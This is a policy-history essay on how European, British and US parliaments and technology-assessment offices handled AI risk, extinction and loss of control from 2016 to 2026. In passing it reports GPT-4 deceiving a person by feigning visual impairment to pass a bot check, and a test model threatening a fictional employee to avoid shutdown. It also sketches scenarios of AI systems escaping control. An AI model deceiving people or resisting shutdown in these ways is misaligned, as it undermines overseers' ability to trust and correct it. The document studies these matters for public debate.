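The inquiry commission could not agree on whether to sort AI systems into classes in advance. It warned against a "blanket suspicion" (translated) of AI and wanted special requirements only for high-risk applications, with existing authorities in charge of their own sectors. However, the group on government wanted every learning system used by the state to be classified. Sector authorities know more about what can go wrong in a hospital or a car, but none of them is responsible for a model that hospitals, carmakers and banks all build on.

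### Five weeks in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. German advisers published two long studies of AI over the following weeks, and the most prominent public warning yet about losing control of AI appeared between the two.

The German Ethics Council, whose members include scholars of medicine, law, philosophy and theology, published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") on 20 March 2023. The president of the Bundestag had requested it in 2020, before chatbots were widely used. The Council examined medicine, schools, public debate and public administration, and asked in each case whether handing a task to a machine widens or narrows what people can do. For example, a program that finds tumours on scans may help a doctor find more of them, but a doctor who stops examining the scans may lose the skill needed to notice the program's mistakes.

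The Council argued that machines do not act, because acting means having reasons and being answerable for them. It also distinguished AI that is useful for more and more tasks, which it treated as a matter of degree, from "strong AI", which would have mental states, insight and emotions as well. On this definition, strong AI is a remote and rather philosophical possibility.

The definition also obscures the dangerous case, because a machine can be dangerous without feelings or insight. A guided missile can hit an aircraft even though it has no reasons for following it and cannot be held responsible. The Council may be right that machines are not moral agents, but in its terms a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would be broad AI, which sounds like the harmless kind.

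Two days after the Council's opinion, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published an open letter. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. Newspapers around the world reported on the letter.

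TAB published its study of ChatGPT, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023), on 21 April 2023. It opens by reporting that within a few months people had used ChatGPT to write speeches for the European Parliament and several German state parliaments, a Christmas sermon and part of an episode of the cartoon *South Park*. ChatGPT had also been used for part of an official answer to a written question from a member of the Bundestag, who learned of this only afterwards.

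Albrecht traces the breakthrough to the transformer, a type of neural network that turns language into numbers so efficiently that developers could train much larger models on much more text. The model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and was trained on 300 billion fragments of text. It could infer a task from a short instruction, which earlier chatbots mostly could not.

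Besides the errors, distortions and disinformation described earlier, Albrecht's list of risks includes:

- people's tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically, which makes its factual errors worse
- spam and more effective phishing
- growing inequality, since using the systems well takes skills and perhaps money that not everybody has
- the concentration of development in a few rich private companies, while public research matters less and less

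Albrecht adds that safeguards such as automatic detection of AI-written text did not yet work well enough. He does not mention losing control of the systems themselves in his summary, although the open letter had put that risk on the evening news a month earlier.

One explanation is that the rapporteurs had asked TAB for a study of ChatGPT in the free version on OpenAI's website. Albrecht kept to this, while taking related models into account, and nobody expected the free version to cause an AI takeover. Like other technology assessors, he also judged opportunities and risks only in the context of particular applications, which makes sense for most of his list.

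Assessing AI by where it is used does not work for every risk. In the documents it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI reported that outside testers had tried to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and had concluded that it could not do so effectively. The testers were examining the model's abilities in general, not its use in a particular setting such as a clinic or newsroom. An assessor could have asked which tests of this kind future models should have to pass, and who should run them.

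Albrecht did come close to the subject elsewhere. He noted that because the systems understand ordinary language, people could use them as a convenient way to operate other computer systems. He rightly counted this among the opportunities, but it also turns a chatbot that only answers questions into a system that does things, which is where the argument about extinction starts.

The Bundestag's committee for education, research and technology assessment discussed the study with experts on 26 April. Its chairman, the Green politician Kai Gehring, later described it as the world's first study of language-processing AI by a parliamentary assessment office. A normal TAB project can take two years, but this one took a few months. As a result, Albrecht formulated questions for further observation, where a TAB report would usually set out options for parliament.

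### The hearing of May 2024

A year later the same committee held a public hearing on a motion by the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, titled "Strengthening artificial intelligence as a key technology for Germany's future" (translated). Gehring opened the hearing by calling AI a prime example of the questions that technology assessment deals with. He said the committee's task was to realise the opportunities and contain the risks. Seven experts had three minutes each for opening statements, and the first four spoke almost entirely about competition, according to the verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024).

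Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI association, quoted a warning he had helped to issue in 2020 about an American monopoly. He said that in the four years since, American companies had invested billions, while the EU had concentrated on regulation and the German government had cut its digital budgets. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, of the start-up association, wanted Germany to compete in AI and not only regulate it. Boris Hollas, a computer scientist from Dresden, warned that training a large language model would occupy a university supercomputer for weeks, and that electricity for such machines cost a third less in Norway.

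Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt compared the 700 graphics processors of a new computer in Hesse with the 10,000 at Meta, and disclosed that he had invested in the German AI company Aleph Alpha. He was the only one of the four to mention the idea of halting AI development. He said that computing power was a means of geopolitical pressure, as shown by the American ban on chip exports to China and "the moratorium for large language models" (translated).

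The signatories of the 2023 letter had proposed a moratorium because they feared that nobody would be able to control the next systems. Kersting treated the proposal as a move in a contest between countries. His suspicion was not absurd, as Musk had signed the letter and founded his own AI company in the same year. But he did not address whether the warning was correct, and neither did anyone else in these opening statements.

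The idea of risk had also shifted in a direction that suited neither tradition. In 2023 Albrecht saw the risks mostly as harms that AI might do to people, whereas Bienert and Büttner-Thiel worried that Germany might have too little AI. That worry had always been part of the German debate, and the inquiry commission had wanted Europe to depend less on foreign providers. Now this worry came first and left less room for any other concern about AI, near or distant.

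### The votes of June 2026

By 2026 the Christian Democrats were governing with the Social Democrats, and the Bundestag was implementing the EU's AI Act in Germany. On 10 June its digital committee dealt with two opposition motions.

The Left wanted the government to take the social risks of AI applications seriously and to oppose any loosening of the European rules. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the party named racist and sexist distortions, decisions that nobody can explain, job losses, badly paid and invisible work behind the systems, surveillance of employees, and electricity consumption. In its motion, the party cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which authorities unlawfully reclaimed money from people whose names they thought were not Dutch.

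The Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the right-wing AfD voted the motion down against the votes of the Greens and the Left. The AfD thought it would slow down competition and innovation. The Social Democrats considered its main aims fulfilled by the government's bill on the AI Act, which went forward for adoption in amended form, according to another Bundestag paper. The Greens found the motion too focused on risks but called the dangers real.

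In their own motion, the Greens asked for a strong and independent supervisory authority with enough staff. In a second paper under the same title, the Bundestag recorded that seven committees rejected the motion on the same day, among them the one responsible for technology assessment. The Greens had also described new risks to consumers, data protection, IT security and fair competition from "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that books a holiday could, for example, favour the hotels that pay its maker. Albrecht had mentioned the convenience of such systems three years earlier. The Greens noticed the risks, though they described them as a matter of consumer protection.

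Neither committee report mentions the possibility that people could lose control of AI, even though members of the Bundestag had already questioned the government in 2025 about a test in which an AI model threatened a fictional employee to avoid being switched off. The nearest thing to a demand for control was a citizen's petition for a permanent authority to approve and supervise AI technologies that directly affect copyright, jobs, security or social life in Germany. Many people worried about extinction would also like an authority that can refuse approval before a system is in use. The digital committee noted that it could not meet the petition's request because it had rejected the Greens' motion.

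### Data centres on the Rhine

The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia has its own inquiry commission on a "smart state in the digitalised society" (translated). It prepared its hearings in the usual way, field by field. In January 2026 it heard evidence on start-ups, industry and medium-sized firms, for which the trade union confederation DGB NRW submitted its *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* (2026).

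Another hearing, early in the year, was about infrastructure and supply chains. In a statement for it, *Unverhältnismäßige KI* ("Disproportionate AI?"), Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin weighed the economic effects of building more AI data centres against the environmental effects. Rehak wrote that digital technologies, and generative AI above all, have immense consequences for water, electricity, land and raw materials, both locally and worldwide. The inquiry commission of 2020 had raised the same issue on a smaller scale, citing an estimate that a single training run of a very large neural network could emit more than 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes.

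Data centres also matter in the British and American debate on extinction, because training the most powerful systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A government that wanted to know who was building such systems, or to stop them, would start with the buildings where the chips are. A state parliament has little use for this idea. The authorities of North Rhine-Westphalia decide whether a data centre may draw groundwater, but they have no say over what its owner trains there.

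## Dutch, Swiss, Nordic, French and Austrian assessments of AI, 2016 to 2026

Like North Rhine-Westphalia, most of Germany's neighbours can do little about how companies train the most powerful AI systems, because nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. But the neighbours' assessment bodies work in different ways, and some choose their own topics, so they are a fair test of whether the German approach to AI was peculiar to Germany, and mostly it was not. Swiss and Austrian assessors also started from the uses of AI, and French advisers worried more about falling behind. However, Dutch assessors briefly discussed human extinction in 2023, and Norwegian assessors devoted a report to superintelligence in 2025.

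### Lay panels in Denmark, five fields in Switzerland

At the Danish Board of Technology, which dates from the 1980s, a consensus conference works like this:

1. The organisers choose a topical and disputed subject and write to a random sample of citizens.
2. From the replies they pick about fifteen people of different ages, occupations and levels of education, none of them specialists.
3. The panel meets for two weekends, reads introductory material, and writes the questions it wants answered. It also has a say in which experts to invite.
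4. At a public conference the experts answer the questions, and the panel cross-examines them.
5. The panel withdraws, often late into the night, and writes down the conclusions its members can agree on.
6. On the last day it reads the document aloud. The experts may correct factual mistakes but can't change the judgements, which then go to members of parliament.

The first of these conferences, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from its first research programme in the field.

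A lay panel has an advantage when a danger is unusual, because its members can ask their own questions rather than their party's. A nurse or a bus driver might well ask an AI developer how anyone would switch the system off. But the organisers choose the subject, and the panel hears only the experts who come. Denmark had little chance to try the method on modern AI with public money, because the government ended the Danish Board of Technology's grant in its budget for 2012. The board continued as an independent foundation funded by projects.

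Switzerland's assessment body, TA-SWISS, is a foundation that belongs to the Swiss academies of sciences and commissions outside researchers. Its main AI study, *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us"), came out in 2020, the same year the Bundestag's inquiry commission reported. Researchers from Zurich, St. Gallen and Vienna examined work, education, consumption, the media and public administration. They wanted people to know when a program is involved in a decision about them. As its title suggests, the study was concerned with people's control over decisions that affect them. Because it divided the subject by field of use, it had the same gap as the commission's report.

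### Public values in the Netherlands

The Dutch Rathenau Institute organises its work around public values, the things a society considers important enough to protect systematically, such as privacy, equal treatment and decent work. In 2017 Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen of the institute wrote *Human Rights in the Robot Age* for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The report proposes two new rights. The first is a right to refuse to be measured, analysed or coached by machines. The second is a right to meaningful human contact, which would let an old woman in a care home insist on a nurse when the home would rather send a robot. The report presents the risk as owners using machines in ways that gradually wear people down.

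In 2023 the institute began publishing shorter reports called "scans". Evaluators had told it to be less modest and take positions in public debate, according to its annual report (Rathenau Instituut, 2024). One scan, requested by the interior ministry, covered generative AI and was published in English as *Generative AI* (Rathenau Instituut, 2024). The assessors read the literature, held workshops and interviewed experts. They grouped the risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, and added the effects on democracy.

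Their search method favoured familiar risks. They searched scientific databases for articles on the ethical, moral, societal and social risks of generative AI, but computer scientists who study whether a system might deceive its developers seldom describe their work in those words.

The assessors still discussed extinction, in a box on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They explained that very autonomous systems might start large-scale operations in pursuit of goals that neither developers nor users had in mind. Some companies and experts therefore warned of existential risks, while others considered AGI speculative and a distraction from disinformation and bias. The assessors did not take sides. In the chapter on safety, they described how GPT-4 had pretended to have a visual impairment to get a person to solve an online puzzle meant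 to keep bots out. They wrote that such cases explain why some people regard the long-term danger as existential.

The example is weaker than it sounds because testers had given the model this task and helped it. But it shows that the assessors were looking for evidence on the part of the argument about goals. TAB had studied the same family of models a few months earlier but examined only the uses of ChatGPT.

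The scan is less clear about "alignment", which it uses in three ways. In one place it means training a model with human raters so that it produces less hateful text. In the box it means the problem of systems that pursue their own goals, and in the chapter on safety it means whether people can trust AI to respect public values and the law. A reader could easily, and wrongly, conclude that training with human raters has solved the problem described in the box.

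The assessors proposed five courses of action: creating a power to take harmful applications off the market, making the law fit for future systems, investing in international AI policy, setting an agenda for socially responsible AI and encouraging public debate. International policy comes closest to addressing the danger described in the box, since it is meant to influence the big companies. In Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, the research coordinator Linda Kool pointed out that policies take time to work, so every citizen and organisation has to decide now whether they can use the technology responsibly. That is sensible advice about errors and privacy, but restraint by Dutch users would hardly affect what an American company trains next.

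The Dutch cabinet adopted much the same vocabulary in its *Government-wide vision on generative AI of the Netherlands* (2024), warning that public values and fundamental rights may be at risk.

### Motions in The Hague

Members of the Dutch parliament came to the subject of control separately. On 28 March 2023, six days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a liberal, submitted a motion asking the government to consider how it could encourage research on AI safety (*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2023). She defined alignment as agreement with society's norms and values, the broadest of the scan's three meanings. A week later the chamber adopted another of her motions, on an integrated vision of new AI products, with only one small group voting against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023).

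By April 2024 the language had become more direct. *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski, 2024) named the risk that people lose control of advanced autonomous systems, alongside automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and disinformation. It asked the government for an international strategy to counter disruptive autonomous systems worldwide. The three signatories came from a new centrist party, a small Christian party and the conservative liberals, so the concern was not limited to one political camp.

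That month HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, also considered the danger in *In de greep van AI* ("In the grip of AI", 2024). Its analysts wrote that the hypothesis of superintelligent systems harming people was gaining ground. They thought the government should anticipate this danger even though it was further off, because nobody can properly install guard rails once a system has outgrown human power. But they also doubted that it was worth spelling out the danger in public, because they thought talk of an existential threat harms society. These two judgements are hard to combine, since a parliament can only fund guard rails if somebody tells it what they are for.

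The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam group, has campaigned to make the public aware of extinction risks. Its influence on the motions is uncertain, because they do not mention it and their wording is closer to that of Dutch security policy than to Bostrom's.

The Dutch government sent parliament an international AI strategy on 3 July 2026. State secretary Aerdts summed up its aims as prosperity and competitiveness, greater autonomy, and AI in line with Dutch values, human rights and safety. The 2024 motion had asked for diplomacy against dangerous systems, but the cabinet now worried mainly about losing access to the best ones. In June Anthropic had turned off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export-control decision, and members of parliament asked how dependent the country was. Aerdts (2026) replied for the cabinet in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* that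 Europe had no alternative of comparable quality.

In 2026 Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, tried to turn the debate back with a long policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. He opened it with the Anthropic blackmail test that members of the Bundestag had also raised, and asked what would happen if people could not switch off a system that ran the power grid. The question is fair, but Dassen went too far in taking the model's behaviour as proof of a goal that nobody had given it, since Anthropic's researchers had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

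Dassen also counted about 25 motions a year on AI, roughly half a per cent of the total, and 916 on asylum over the same period. Forty of the AI motions were mainly about opportunities, and of the 29 that expressed concern, only eight asked for regulation. Motions are an imperfect measure of attention, though an easy one to use, and their flaws are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Dassen's remedies include a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To make it enforceable, he wanted scientists and companies such as ASML to develop a mechanism inside AI chips that shows where and how people use them. ASML is the Dutch firm that builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has some power over what other countries train. But the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons, and a close copy would leave the most dangerous AI systems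 with the United States and China, the countries most likely to build them. Dassen also proposed an independent AI council and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) had already requested such a council in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* because they thought the government had a blind spot.

### France before the Paris summit

In September 2023 the French prime minister appointed a commission on AI led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the executive Anne Bouverot. Its members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the best-known critics of the extinction argument. LeCun argues that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that intelligence does not by itself produce this desire. This is a good reply to the fear of power-hungry robots,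 but it does not answer the claim that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off.

The commission reported in March 2024 and asked for about five billion euros of public and private money a year for five years. It warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, which offers little guidance on extinction risk.

In November 2024 the parliamentary assessment office OPECST, which had set out to demystify AI in 2017, published *ChatGPT, et après ?* ("ChatGPT, and then what?"), by the deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin. Five of its eighteen recommendations concerned the AI summit that France was to host in February 2025. The three legislators wanted governments to stop focusing only on risks. They had a point, because earlier summits had concentrated on the most advanced systems, and many governments cared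 more about jobs, culture or access. But a summit is one of the few occasions on which governments can bargain with the companies that build those systems, and a broader agenda leaves less time for that.

### What the network asked its members

EPTA, the European assessors' network, writes a joint report every year. The 2023 report, published by CAPCIT (2023), the Catalan parliament's advisory board for science and technology, covered generative AI. The 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, came from Oslo. In the project description, the network noted that large technology companies lead the field with "the explicit goal of creating artificial general intelligence". It concluded that the discussion was about how to strengthen democratic governance of AI and build a resilient infrastructure. It could also have asked what would happen if the companies reached their goal.

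Nineteen members and associates contributed to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), each covering the same three topics: AI in election campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and the democratic control of AI. The report's list of questions begins with whether anyone had used AI in campaigning in the member's country and whether this had caused controversy. A national office can answer these questions from the record, but no record could yet exist of a general AI escaping democratic control.

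The German chapter, TAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie?* (2024), shows the strength of this approach by checking an alarming forecast against events. Experts had expected deepfakes (fabricated but realistic recordings) to play a large part in the elections of 2024. The assessors found only a few, and no evidence that any had decided an election. In the best-known case, activists made a video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz seemed to call for a ban on the AfD, and a Berlin court stopped them from distributing it. The assessors do use the word "existential", but to describe how important an authority's decisions can be for a citizen, which is why they wrote that the technology must be very reliable.

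EPTA's joint report for 2025 was about the energy mix. However, EPTA also lists newer projects by its members, including a German one on the potential and risks of AI agents and Dutch work on digital autonomy and on whether convenience serves people.

### Norway's four futures

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) is an independent body that advises parliament and government. In December 2025 the board and Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) published *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter* ("Superintelligence, power and human rights") (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025). It opens with a line from Karel Čapek's novel *War with the Newts* about a planet that has no room for two powers that both want to rule it.

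They started from Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, then set out the dispute about it. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at most tasks by 2047, considerably earlier than the date in the survey that Peter Bentley had mocked in 2018. They contrasted this with the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect slow and manageable progress because companies, laws and habits delay the use of any new technology. They reported the warnings of extinction at some length and added that hype serves critics who want to sound an alarm as well as companies that want money.

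Assessors in the German tradition often stop about there. The Norwegians went on, because they thought losing control could be so serious that it deserved attention even if superintelligence never comes. They imagined the year 2030 in four versions:

- Companies have control. People's rights then depend in practice on contract terms and on what pays.
- States have control. Norway has its own superintelligence, which improves welfare services and emergency planning, while surveillance grows and officials find it harder and harder to overrule the machine.
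- Global institutions have control. American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' systems have been communicating without human involvement. The frightened great powers agree to slow development, withdraw some of the most advanced models and forbid systems to change their own code unsupervised.
- Nobody has control. Thousands of groups run open or leaked models. One system finds an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and others use the same model to breed resistant bacteria.

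The legal analysis explains why control matters to human rights lawyers. Human rights law has two parties, a state with duties and people with rights. A superintelligence that acts on its own would be neither, so a court would have nobody to hold responsible for what it did. This approach is original, and it raises the problem of loss of control without estimating its probability. Alfred Nordmann's complaint that the "if" vanishes from speculative scenarios does not apply either, since these scenarios are openly hypothetical.

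The scenarios are weaker on the technical problem. The question of who controls a superintelligence is about power, and it assumes that somebody can control one. In the third future, institutions restrain dangerous systems with a global superintelligence that has the authority of a court. But if people don't know how to make a superintelligence do what they want, they would have the same problem with a more powerful one. The fourth future ends in lawlessness, with the rich buying private protection, rather than in extinction. The text also conflates the open letter of March 2023 with a separate statement on extinction from two months later, which suggests that the field was still rather new to its writers.

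Still, *Superintelligence, power and human rights*, the Norwegian Board of Technology's English summary, calls for measures that safety researchers also want: systems that outsiders can audit, transparency and effective enforcement. It also calls for international rules, because a single state probably could not regulate superintelligence alone.

### How topics reach the Austrian parliament

The Austrian parliament receives a monitoring report on future topics every six months. The Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna (ITA) writes it with ITAS in Karlsruhe, so German assessors help choose what Austrian politicians read about. The November 2025 edition of *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Gudowsky-Blatakes et al., 2025) introduced AI data centres and AI tutors and updated entries on emotion recognition and on a language model that is not centred on English. The next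 edition, in May 2026 (Fischer, Frey et al., 2026), added AI's effect on skills and first jobs and revised the entries on chatbots for lonely people and on generative AI and democracy. ITA also wrote a full study for parliament on generative AI and democracy, *Generative AI* (2025).

The teams collect candidates from journals, conferences and databases, compare them with parliament's agenda, and choose six new topics in a workshop. A topic should matter within about ten years, have some connection to Austria and fall within parliament's powers. Workshop participants also consider whether a development is realistic.

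Loss of control would do well on some of these tests. Many researchers expect very capable systems within ten years, and the assessors prefer problems that concern several committees or that others have overlooked. Its weak connection with Austria, which faces the same danger as everywhere else and builds none of the systems, is only part of the obstacle. Solar storms and the crowding of the Earth's orbit are global too, and the assessors included both. They described how one collision in orbit could set off a chain of others and knock out important satellites. Like OTA with nuclear war, they were willing to write about a disaster when they could see how it would happen.

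The May 2026 edition still brought superintelligence to the Austrian parliament's attention, in a section at the back. Fischer and colleagues had gone through 67 recent publications by other members of the network and proposed twelve for a closer look, including the Norwegian report and a German study of old wind turbine blades. They chose studies on subjects for which Austria had no specific study of its own, and evidently did not count the two-page 2018 note on existential risk. In a footnote they mentioned that parliament could commission a short version of any of the twelve, adapted to Austrian conditions.

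## Extinction as a subject for hearings in London and Washington, 2016 to 2026

Superintelligence came up in the Austrian parliament in 2026 as the subject of one of twelve foreign studies suggested to members. In London it had come up ten years earlier, in the first question of a hearing. On 24 May 2016 Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI by quoting Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the reply of Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, that AI of the kind people see in films was "an extremely long way away".

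### Hawking in the introduction

The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He told the MPs that, across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. Blackwood asked what legislators should do about it now. He advised them to write rules for the next few years that would still work if the systems became much more capable, rather than try to settle the long-term questions. That is a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because such rules do little harm if the danger never comes. He added that research into controlling future versions would be premature for most technologies, but not for AI, because its effects might be so extreme.

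*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published in October by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted in its introduction the warning of Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". In their conclusions, the MPs listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as serious ethical issues. They quoted Cotton-Barratt on opaque algorithms, patients' data and Britain's lead in the field. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*.

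The MPs came closest to the argument about extinction in one sentence about a "kill switch". DeepMind and academics at Oxford were working on code that would let people interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid interruption. Paul Schreiber's earlier proposal for a switch on mobile robots had not covered systems that might learn to do this.

Two years later the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018). The report covers prejudice in automated systems, data monopolies, jobs, health care and opaque decisions, much the same subjects that the Bundestag's inquiry commission was about to take up. The peers had discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. The committee's chairman wrote in PoliticsHome's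 *The future of Artificial Intelligence* that the committee had looked beyond forecasts of doom. The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, objected the day after the report came out that the peers should not have left superintelligence out.

The conclusions of British committees up to 2018 would hardly have surprised anyone in Karlsruhe, but the choice of witnesses would have, because researchers from Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart by then regularly gave evidence. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which sat in 2020 and 2021, also invited a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to its session on technology.

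### A letter and a sentence

In October 2022 the Commons committee began another inquiry, into the governance of AI. UK Parliament's transcript of a hearing in January 2023 begins with a question about why nobody can agree on a definition of AI. Michael Osborne of Oxford replied that the field covers many kinds of algorithm, and that intelligence is poorly understood even in animals. In 2016 Osborne had told the committee that researchers had neglected the interpretation of their systems. At the 2023 hearing he compared the danger from advanced AI with that from nuclear weapons. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who appeared with him, said that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

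Two months later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a pause. In it, the institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and added, "That point is now." The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. Mila, the Canadian institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, but no laboratory paused.

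The letter's drafters asked about propaganda and the loss of satisfying jobs, subjects that German assessors cared about, before they asked about losing control. Even so, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models replied within days that the letter distracted people from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Most of them worked in the United States, so Americans were early and forceful in making an objection that sounds typically European in this debate.

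On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement called for no specific action. None of those three had signed the open letter that March, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

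The signatures show that the fear was not a fringe opinion among people who understood the technology. They do not indicate how likely extinction is, since someone who put the odds at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who put them at one in two. Sceptics suspected the companies of advertising the power of their products, or of inviting rules that only large firms could afford to follow. That may explain some of the signatures, but not Hinton's or Bengio's, because neither was selling a chatbot.

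### The Senate witnesses

Two weeks before the statement, on 16 May, Altman had testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with remarks that ChatGPT had written and that software read in a clone of his voice.

Blumenthal then reminded Altman of his 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal added that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman answered that his company and its industry might cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong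 it could go "quite wrong".

The senator took extinction to mean unemployment, and Altman did not correct him. But Altman did ask for an agency that would license the most powerful models and test whether they could copy themselves or escape into the wild. Montgomery disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a principle German assessors had followed for thirty years.

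On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. These three were more direct:

- Amodei sorted the risks into short, medium and long term and spent most of his time on the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months. He concluded that within two or three years AI might supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people cannot find in textbooks or on the internet.
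- Bengio said that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and that he now thought a few years or decades more likely.
- Russell asked how people could keep power, forever, over machines more powerful than themselves. He wanted every system to have a switch, which its operators would have to use if it copied itself or broke into other computers. Regulators should take a product off the market for anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

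An assessment office could have used Amodei's evidence because he named a mechanism, a group of experts who had tested it and a date. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had similarly worked from mechanisms when it estimated the deaths from a nuclear attack. Amodei's forecast also held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with little training make the weapons he had warned about. Nobody at the hearing offered comparable evidence on losing control of AI, and Russell relied on the argument about goals.

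Neither hearing led to a federal licensing law. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley kept trying, and in 2025 introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to government tests, including for loss of control. Other senators had turned to competition with China. Altman told the Commerce Committee in May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The Bundestag's research committee had also turned to competitiveness a year earlier, when most of its experts spoke about Germany's lack of computing power.

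### Twelfth of twelve

The Commons committee published its interim report on the governance of AI on 31 August 2023. It named twelve challenges: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, opaque systems, open-source code, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and, last, the "existential challenge". The MPs noted that some people consider AI a major threat to human life, and wrote that if this is a possibility, governments must protect national security.

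The British MPs put the threat of extinction on a list of issues that the government had to answer, alongside copyright and liability. They did not endorse the fear or explain how the threat might arise, but no Bundestag committee had gone as far by then. The German inquiry commission of 2020 had left the subject out.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the risk of extinction the central subject of his AI summit at Bletchley Park. He told the public beforehand that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. On 1 November 2023 twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and Germany, signed a declaration with the European Union recognising that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories did not mention extinction, and they also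 listed bias, privacy and fairness among their concerns. The summit's lasting results were a British AI Safety Institute, an understanding that companies would let governments test models, and a scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio.

Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued for a broader meaning of "existential" in a speech while she was in London for the summit. When a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health insurance, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" TAB's assessors later used the word in the same sense. A British academic told a UK parliamentary hearing that Britain had slipped behind Singapore in a ranking of countries' readiness for AI because it was concentrating on the one aspect the summit dealt with.

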